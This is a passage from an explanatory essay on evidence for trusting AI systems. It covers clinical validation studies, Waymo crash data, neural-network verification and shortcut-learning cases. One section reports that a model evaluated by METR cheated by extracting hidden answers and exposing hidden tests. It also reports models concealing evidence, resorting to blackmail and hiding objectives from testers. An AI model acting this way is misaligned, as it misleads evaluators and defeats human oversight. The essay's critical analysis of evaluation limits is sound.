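Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, so a vendor's figures can hold up. But when the researchers set the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss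 many cases or give its staff far too many alerts.

The results also leave out some of the hardest patients, because the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded people who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. The head of radiology could do the same by letting the tool score her own department's scans for a few months without changing the order of the queue. She would see where the tool would have placed urgent scans, but still not whether patients would have done better.

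### The MASAI trial

It takes a trial to find out whether patients do better, and the largest in this area is MASAI, a Swedish study of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

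The researchers assigned women to groups at random, so the usual worry about differences between old and new patients doesn't arise within the trial. They also measured how radiologists and software performed together, as critics of accuracy scores had asked. Their main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years. Interval cancers include those that screening missed, and they tend to be aggressive.

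| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group 93. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported this under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", which claims too much. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An expert panel also called the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not worse by more than 20%, and they narrowly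 succeeded because the upper limit was 18%. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, so a health service short of radiologists has a good reason to adopt the method even if it finds no more of the dangerous cancers.

It is harder to say whether screening with AI finds more of the cancers that would cause harm. It found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, and that fall may be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light after the two years, or never. The expert panel thought they were evidence of a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel may be right, but a cancer that would never have harmed anyone is also likely to be small when screening finds it. Longer follow-up could help settle the question, as could a count of deaths, which the trial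 did not report.

Gommers and colleagues list a cancer charity, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government as the trial's funders, so the evidence does not depend on the software's maker. However, the evidence is specific to the version tested, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for version 1.7. This may be an improvement, but the top score decides which mammograms get a second radiologist, so a clinic that installs version 2.1 is using a somewhat different procedure from the one in the trial.

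### Waymo's driverless cars

Nobody has run a randomised trial of driverless cars on public roads, but there are now extensive driving records. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure compares about 3 crashes with about 58 expected at the human rate. Although 3 is a small count, chance could hardly explain so large a difference.

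The comparison depends heavily on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. It uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo. On the other hand, the comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and the human drivers include those who were drunk or half asleep. Waymo defends including them on the ground that its cars would replace such drivers. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver would need a comparison with sober drivers, but Waymo says it lacks the public data to make one.

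The company therefore chose the method and supplied the data, although other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

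| | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 | IIHS: crashes worth reporting to police, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The columns count different crashes over different periods, and the Austin figure from IIHS comes from few miles, so the figures for each city need not match. San Francisco still stands out. This may be partly because of the weight Waymo gives to busy districts, since its human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix. The second column is also not fully independent, because IIHS relied on the companies' own crash reports and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their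 crash rates.

Deaths are rarer than injuries, and the 3/n rule applies here again. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Even 271 million miles without a death would only support a rate below about 11 per billion, so the mileage alone cannot yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Many people think the public will expect driverless cars to be at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Showing this would take 30 billion miles without a death, about 110 times what Waymo has driven. The company also approves each software release separately, so its miles were driven by a series of systems and are weaker evidence about the newest one.

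The injury figures are still strong evidence that Waymo's cars have hurt fewer people than ordinary traffic would have on the streets and in the weather where they operate. They provide little evidence about how safely the cars drive in snow, because hardly any falls in these cities.

### Models that cheat and models that hide

Language models that write and run their own code may be able to make their test results look better than their abilities, which a driverless car cannot do with its crash record. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, measures a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of software tasks (METR, 2026), but the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed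 the expected answer, and in others it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR trusts |

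Each way of scoring the cheating can be defended. A model that cheats has not done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, and finding a way round the rules is itself a skill. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so the test it had designed for the purpose could not settle how capable the model was. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others of its time, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI capabilities.

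METR caught the cheating in this case. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is about faults that never appear in a test. A model might have a hidden objective, such as favouring its developer's products, but behave perfectly whenever it is tested. Its test record would be identical to that of a model with no such objective. The 3/n rule works because each new case gives a faulty system another chance to fail. A model that always hides its fault from testers has no chance of failing in any of the cases, so 3,000 clean tests, or even three million, should not reduce suspicion of such a fault.

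Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing can show that a model has a given ability, or that its bias stays within stated limits. They object to using it as proof that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive people, which they say recent laws and guidelines increasingly expect. For such claims they want evidence from inside the model. They cite experiments in which a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity caught at least 95% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This result is promising, but the researchers knew which answers were deceptive, and a tester looking for an unknown objective would not know this.

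The argument holds fully only for a model that recognises every test, and real models presumably miss some. How much the tests show therefore depends on how often the model can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Then only about 30 of the 3,000 tests could have exposed it, and the upper bound on how often it misbehaves when it does not detect a test rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If it recognises half of them, the bound is only 1 in 500.

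METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but it did not say how often the model recognised a test. Seth and Sankarapu refer to experiments in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models distinguished tests from real use. These findings give testers reason to worry, but testers need to know how often models recognise tests to judge how far to discount a clean test record.

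METR found the faults it saw somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches its model cheating and concealing misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. This inference is reasonable for clumsy misbehaviour but weaker for a model that hides well. METR acknowledges that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A cleaner record could therefore mean a better model or better-hidden faults, and METR thinks nobody can tell which from the usual tests before release, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

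## What mathematical proof can guarantee

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range, such as all the scans that differ from an existing one by a few shades of grey. Tests can only sample the inputs that a model might meet. A model cannot pass verification by behaving well only when it detects a test, because the proof also covers inputs in the range that it would not detect as tests.

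### Bounding every output

A neural network is a model built in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. Take a tiny network with one input x, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose engineers need to know that y never exceeds 0.6. The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which carries only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the calculation. Since x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) does too, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Their difference, y, must therefore lie between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct, but they are too loose to show that y never exceeds 0.6. For y to reach 1, ReLU(x) would have to be 1 while ReLU(x − 0.5) was 0. No value of x makes both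 true, but interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it doesn't track that both terms depend on the same x.

The engineers can get a tighter bound by splitting the range of x at 0.5 and keeping y as a formula in x. When x is at most 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0, so y = x and lies between 0 and 0.5. When x is at least 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5, and y never exceeds 0.6. They need the formula as well as the split, because plain intervals on the upper half still give an upper limit of 1.

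Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. A network with 300 ReLUs, each on or off, has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore first try to bound each ReLU with straight lines. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, with no splitting. ReLU(z) is also never less than 0, but that line gives only y ≤ 1. The best tools search for good lines and split only where the resulting bounds are too loose.

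If the bounds are too loose, the verifier returns "don't know". Such a method is called sound because every property it proves does hold, and incomplete because it fails to prove some properties that also hold. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that these methods "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations" but work well in practice.

### What current verifiers can handle

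Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 questions. Each question pairs a network with a property and a time limit, and a tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample or give up. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them. That figure flatters the field, because almost a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A few of the benchmarks give a better idea:

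| Networks | Parameters | Proved by the winner | Counterexample found | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
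| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than a network's size. In some of the VGGNet-16 questions, only one pixel can change, which presumably makes them easier. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but in their questions every pixel can change by one brightness level in 255, and transformers (the design behind large language models) contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already reduced the number of layers in these transformers to make verification feasible, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

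One tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer questions, but it finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. A tool loses points for a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample, and the designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find one. A program that always printed "proved" would have got the same perfect score on these questions, so the competition results don't show whether ACT's developers found a better method.

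Like other software, verifiers have bugs. NeuralSAT came fourth with 94 wrong or unsupported answers. The winner had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up had none, although its developers had produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic but computers round, so an output very close to a limit may cross it in practice.

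Even when researchers train networks to be easy to verify, the guarantees are partial. One such network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of all the photographs, a verifier could prove that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 levels in 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network trained for the purpose classified 57.2% correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%.

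Large language models are much harder to verify. *BEAVER* (2025) explains that existing verifiers are designed for networks that turn each input into one fixed output. A language model picks each word partly at random and feeds it back in before picking the next, so a proof would have to cover every text the model might produce, including very rare ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The proofs cover attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier words, in the first two layers and for small ranges around a handful of sample inputs. They are far from a guarantee that the model will never explain how to make a poison, and current models are probably thousands of times larger.

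### The specification problem

Even if a verifier could handle the hospital's scan-reading tool, engineers would still need a property to prove. They want to prove that every scan showing a collapsed lung goes near the front of the queue, but nobody can write that as a formula, because nobody can define in terms of pixel values which scans show a collapsed lung. The same is true of tumours. If someone could write such a definition, the hospital could run it directly and would not need a trained model.

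Researchers therefore prove properties they can state mathematically. For images this is usually local robustness, which means that slight changes to the pixels of a scan labelled by a doctor leave the output the same. The guarantee covers only images nearly identical to the labelled scans, and a new patient's scan will differ from all of them by far more than that. It also doesn't rule out decisions made for bad reasons. A tool that relied on the mark a portable scanner leaves on its images could be provably robust, because the mark would survive tiny changes to the pixels.

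Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are quantities engineers already reason about. Collins Aerospace gave the competition three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie within given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 of the company's questions, 17 of them with a counterexample.

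Language is at the other extreme. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise, for example, a user asking whether a chatbot is a robot, so that the chatbot can tell the truth. To state this mathematically, the designers generated paraphrases of each question, converted every paraphrase into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property to be proved is that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. A proof would not cover a user whose wording falls outside the box. The box also contains points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be failures that no user could cause.

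Another way to describe realistic inputs is to have a second neural network generate them. One benchmark consists of 72 questions about whether a handwritten-digit classifier correctly identifies every slanted digit that such a generator can produce within set limits. Six tools settled all of them. But the proof covers only the digits the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these match what people write.

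### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world as well as about its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. For the scan-reading tool, the world model would have to describe how quickly untreated patients get worse and how radiologists work through a queue.

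Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has good enough models of biology or human behaviour to extend a strong guarantee to the physical world. He adds that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Defenders can reply that a world model may include its own uncertainty. They can also rightly say that critics can read and dispute its assumptions, which is impossible with a neural network's millions of parameters. But with a model that allows for everything unknown about a sick patient, almost no action might be provably safe.

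The proposal looks most plausible where the physics is well understood. The competition's power-grid problems are a small example, which involve checking whether a network's suggested settings could violate known limits on voltage or power flow by more than a set amount. But Bloomfield and Rushby think that even in ordinary engineering, stating the assumptions about a system's environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the work.

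### Proving a guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather rely on simple components called guards. They call this approach the dependability perspective and contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers seek assurance about the AI component itself. Most real designs would fall between the two. A guard might use some machine learning, as long as a simpler guard backs it up and the last guard is conventional software that engineers fully understand.

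The hospital's two-hour limit on waiting is one such guard. Suppose a timer moves any scan to the front of the queue after 95 minutes, the radiologist takes at most five minutes per scan, and no more than four overdue scans are ever waiting together. She may need five minutes to finish her current scan and 20 for the overdue ones, so she reads every scan within 95 + 5 + 20 = 120 minutes. Engineers can prove that the timer works and that the ranking software cannot alter it, but not that the assumptions about the radiologist's workload will hold. Those assumptions would fail if a bus crash brought in many patients at once.

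The guarantee is also narrow. A tool that ranked scans at random would satisfy the two-hour rule, so the hospital still needs to test whether the tool ranks them well.

Guards are harder to build when they have to perceive the world. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can slow by 6 metres per second every second needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. A guard can apply that formula correctly and still let the car hit a lorry, because it relies on a camera and a trained model for the distance to the lorry. If the model misses the lorry, the guard treats the road as empty.

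Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to reduce this dependence, including using diverse perception systems and limiting each one to a narrow set of driving conditions. If two systems each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if the second also misses one in ten of the obstacles that the first misses, perhaps because of fog, both miss one in 10,000. The benefit depends on how often the systems fail together, which someone has to measure.

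Developers can also enforce formal rules on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using other software. A rule against payments above £500 without the user's approval is easy to enforce, because the amount is a number and the approval is a record. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that check such rules in milliseconds while an agent works, but it lists translating ordinary-language requirements into formal rules as an open problem. For example, nobody knows how to formally write a rule against pressuring elderly customers, which would be much more valuable than a payment limit.

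### Checking each answer

For some tasks, people can check an AI system's output instead of the system itself. Mathematics is the best case. In the proof assistant Lean, every step of a proof is written in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that language models suit this work well, because they are good at proposing plausible proofs and the kernel rejects the wrong ones. Even an unreliable model cannot get an invalid proof accepted unless the kernel is faulty.

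In October 2026, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a set of 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A mathematician can run the checker on the Lean proofs herself, without having access to the model or trusting OpenAI.

Anyone relying on a machine-checked proof still has to read the theorem. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but it cannot detect that the statement is the wrong one. Suppose a model must solve x² = 3x and gives x = 3. Lean will accept a proof that 3 satisfies the equation, although 0 does too. To show that an answer is complete, someone has to state the stronger theorem that x² = 3x only if x is 0 or 3. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that even when Lean checks each step of a model's reasoning, the model still chooses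 the statements and the cases they cover. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers gives 2 − 3 = 0, so a theorem may not mean what a casual reader thinks it does.

If the statement is right and the kernel has checked the proof, belief in the theorem is about as well justified as belief in anything, even if the proof runs to a million lines and nobody understands it. The kernel has checked this particular proof, and it is short enough for people to read. By contrast, doctors who gave aspirin before anyone could explain it were relying on a record of past patients, which later patients might not match. Without knowing why the theorem is true, however, people cannot easily judge whether the same method would work on a similar problem or which assumption they could drop. The proof also does not justify trust in the model's next answer if that answer comes without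 a proof. The 722 manuscripts are evidence that the model is good at mathematics, but an unchecked manuscript needs a referee, just as it would if a gifted person had written it.

Most decisions do not come with anything a kernel could check. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, try to apply a similar check to ordinary prose. They argue that people's brains are opaque too, and that society manages by judging the arguments people give, so it should judge machines the same way. Their system extracts the claims from a risk assessment written by AI agents and labels pairs of claims as supporting each other, conflicting or unrelated. A logic solver then works out which sets of claims can be accepted together, and known facts can rule out claims that contradict them.

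The solver is exact, but a trained classifier supplies the labels. On a collection of short argumentative texts, the deployed version of the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed and false links. If the classifier overlooks a contradiction, the solver will accept an argument that contradicts itself. Even a consistent argument may have false premises or have played no part in producing the decision. The method is useful for catching some mistakes, but it provides nothing close to Lean's guarantee.

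### A theorem about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

It would be simpler to have a system so accurate that nobody needed to check its answers. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such a system must fall short somewhere. They show that no system can have all three of the following properties:

- Accuracy: every answer the system gives is correct. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
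- Trust: some group of people assume that the system is accurate. They may do so because of a proof, a test record or anything else.
- Human-level reasoning: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. It starts with a system, A, whose task is to decide whether a computer program always stops or may run for ever. A second program, G, runs A on G's own code. G goes into an endless loop if A answers "always stops", and stops if A gives any other answer.

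If A answers that G always stops, G runs for ever and the answer is false. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can reach this conclusion, but A cannot give it as an answer without making it false.

This version assumes that A always finishes and never acts at random. Panigrahy and Sharan remove those assumptions by giving G two inputs, a program P and a record T of a possible run of A on P. If T is valid and ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the result with "Not" in front of it. Otherwise G returns 0. If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when P always stops. But if some valid record ended with the verdict that G always stops, then G, given its own code and that record, would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. So no run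 of A on G reaches the correct verdict that G always stops, whatever random choices A makes.

The theorem does not show that people can outthink machines. The people in the proof know something about G only because they assume that A is accurate, and a second machine with the same assumption could reach the same conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's work that human minds can do what no machine can. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of trust, whether a system counts as human-level can depend on what people assume about it, so an accurate system might lose that status when people begin to trust it, even if the system stays the same.

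The theorem's practical reach is limited mainly because its definition of accuracy allows no errors. The scan-reading tool misses 5% of urgent scans, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it wouldn't apply to a tool that missed one in a billion either. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities, but that standard is also strict because the probability must be about right for each individual program. A hospital would normally be content with a tool whose probabilities were right on average across its patients. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and still useful.

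The theorem applies to an ideal verifier that is never wrong, that engineers assume is never wrong, and that can settle every question a person can. Engineers lose little by giving up the third property, because when the verifier returns "don't know" for a program, they can rewrite the program in a form it can check.

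## Case reports of accurate systems with the wrong reasons

A model can have a high test score or a proof of local robustness and still rely on shortcuts. The portable scanner's mark was an invented example, but researchers have found many real shortcuts. One of the best known comes from a 1990s pneumonia project.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, their area under the ROC curve was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that weights each fact about a patient and adds up the results. On another set, the networks led by only about 0.02. Despite the networks'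 accuracy, the researchers decided they were too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression.

They changed their minds because of a less accurate model made of rules that a person could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The researchers took this to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients immediately, some perhaps to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues present this explanation as established, though in the other account it is the doctors' informed guess.

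If the doctors were right, the rule correctly forecast what happened to asthmatics who received prompt, intensive treatment. But hospitals were going to use the forecasts to decide whom to admit. They would have sent asthmatics home as low-risk patients, without the care that had kept them alive. The networks never reached a clinical trial, so no patients were harmed, and the number who would have died is unknown.

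The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern, since they had trained on the same data. They knew how to correct it, for instance by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might have learned to send them home too. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see that mistake and fix it by changing one weight.

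Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analyzed data from 14,199 of the project's patients with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each fact about a patient. It scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is more complex and hard to read, so on this data they lost no accuracy by using a model they could inspect. The new model also rated asthmatics as low-risk. It did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

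In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under their usual care. The same model, with the same accuracy, can therefore deserve trust for setting premiums but not for deciding whom to admit.

### A photographer's tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type, that both did well on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For each photograph, they computed a heatmap estimating how much each pixel had contributed to the classifier's answer. On some horse pictures, the older classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

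The researchers then checked this by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the older classifier much less likely to answer "horse" but hardly changed the neural network's output. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show directly that the tag affected the answer.

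The neural network had also learned a shortcut, using a blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. People who looked through the heatmaps missed this, and the researchers found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. The same program showed that the older classifier also recognised some horses from the animal and its rider, so one model can rely on relevant features for some answers and irrelevant ones for others.

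Nobody was relying on these classifiers to find horses, so the flaw mainly harmed research. The photographs came from a well-known competition, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the entrants noticed the tags for many years. During that time, they were comparing methods partly by how well the methods detected a copyright notice.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

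In 2020, many groups announced models that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the groups had often taken all their infected patients' scans from one source and all the others from another. Any difference between the two sources, even in how they labelled their images, would then separate the infected from the uninfected perfectly. Most groups had published instructions for building their models instead of the models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave and his colleagues therefore trained hundreds of their own versions.

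DeGrave and colleagues' main training set combined 408 scans of infected patients, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 scans from a single American hospital. The models achieved an area under the curve of 0.992 on new scans from the same sources, but 0.76 on scans from Spain. Since 0.5 is no better than chance, they had lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing (0.232 out of 0.492). The researchers also trained models on the Spanish scans, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same region, and expected these to do better elsewhere. These models scored 0.995 on Spanish scans and 0.70 on scans from the original sources.

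Heatmaps often highlighted the letters that radiographers put on an X-ray to mark the left or right side. The style of these letters differed between sources. When the researchers swapped the letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's scans, the model's estimated probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. For the infected patient, the estimate fell only from almost 100% to about 99%, so the model also used other information.

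The drop in Spain might instead have come from differences in how visible the disease was. Scans in scientific papers probably show unusually clear signs of disease, while some infected patients in Spain had normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, but the drop remained.

Supporters had proposed using such models where laboratory tests were scarce, or to check negative results that doctors doubted. A hospital that did so might have put infected patients on ordinary wards because of the style of lettering on its X-rays.

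### Why training produces shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the examples, and a correct answer counts the same whatever the reason for it. A model will therefore tend to use any feature that predicts the label, especially one that is easier to detect than the disease. Developers usually test the model on examples held back from the same collection, in which the feature predicts the label just as well.

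Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old scans, of which 50 are urgent. The portable scanner's mark appears on 40 of the urgent scans and on 95 of the other 950. A model that puts marked scans first and orders the rest at random will place about 41 of the 50 urgent scans in the first 200. It will do about as well on test scans from the same hospital. If the hospital then starts using the portable scanner for everyone, every scan will have the mark and the model will order them all at random, so only about 10 of the 50 urgent scans will be in the first 200.

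The shortcut harms patients even before the hospital changes scanners. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a model with a shortcut as overconfident about one group of patients and underconfident about the other. In this example, most of the ten urgent patients without the mark would wait at the back of the queue, and nobody could tell from the good overall score.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists features that researchers have found medical models using as shortcuts, including the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, chest drains and a surgeon's pen marks on skin. A drain would be a particularly bad shortcut for the scan-reading tool. Doctors insert one to treat a collapsed lung, so the tool would detect patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. *RoentMod* (2025) argues that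 models trained to report many findings on a chest X-ray may also use one finding as a shortcut to another that often accompanies it.

### Medical questions answered without the picture

Language models that accept images can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question had a short case history and at least one medical image. When the researchers asked the same questions without the images, OpenAI's GPT-5 kept most of its score.

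| Questions put to GPT-5 | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

The results in the first two rows may be harmless, since a good case history can be enough for a doctor too. The result in the last row is harder to excuse, because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer those 175 questions from the text alone, and random guessing would score 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. It had apparently relied on which options appeared together, perhaps because it had seen the questions online during training. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want.

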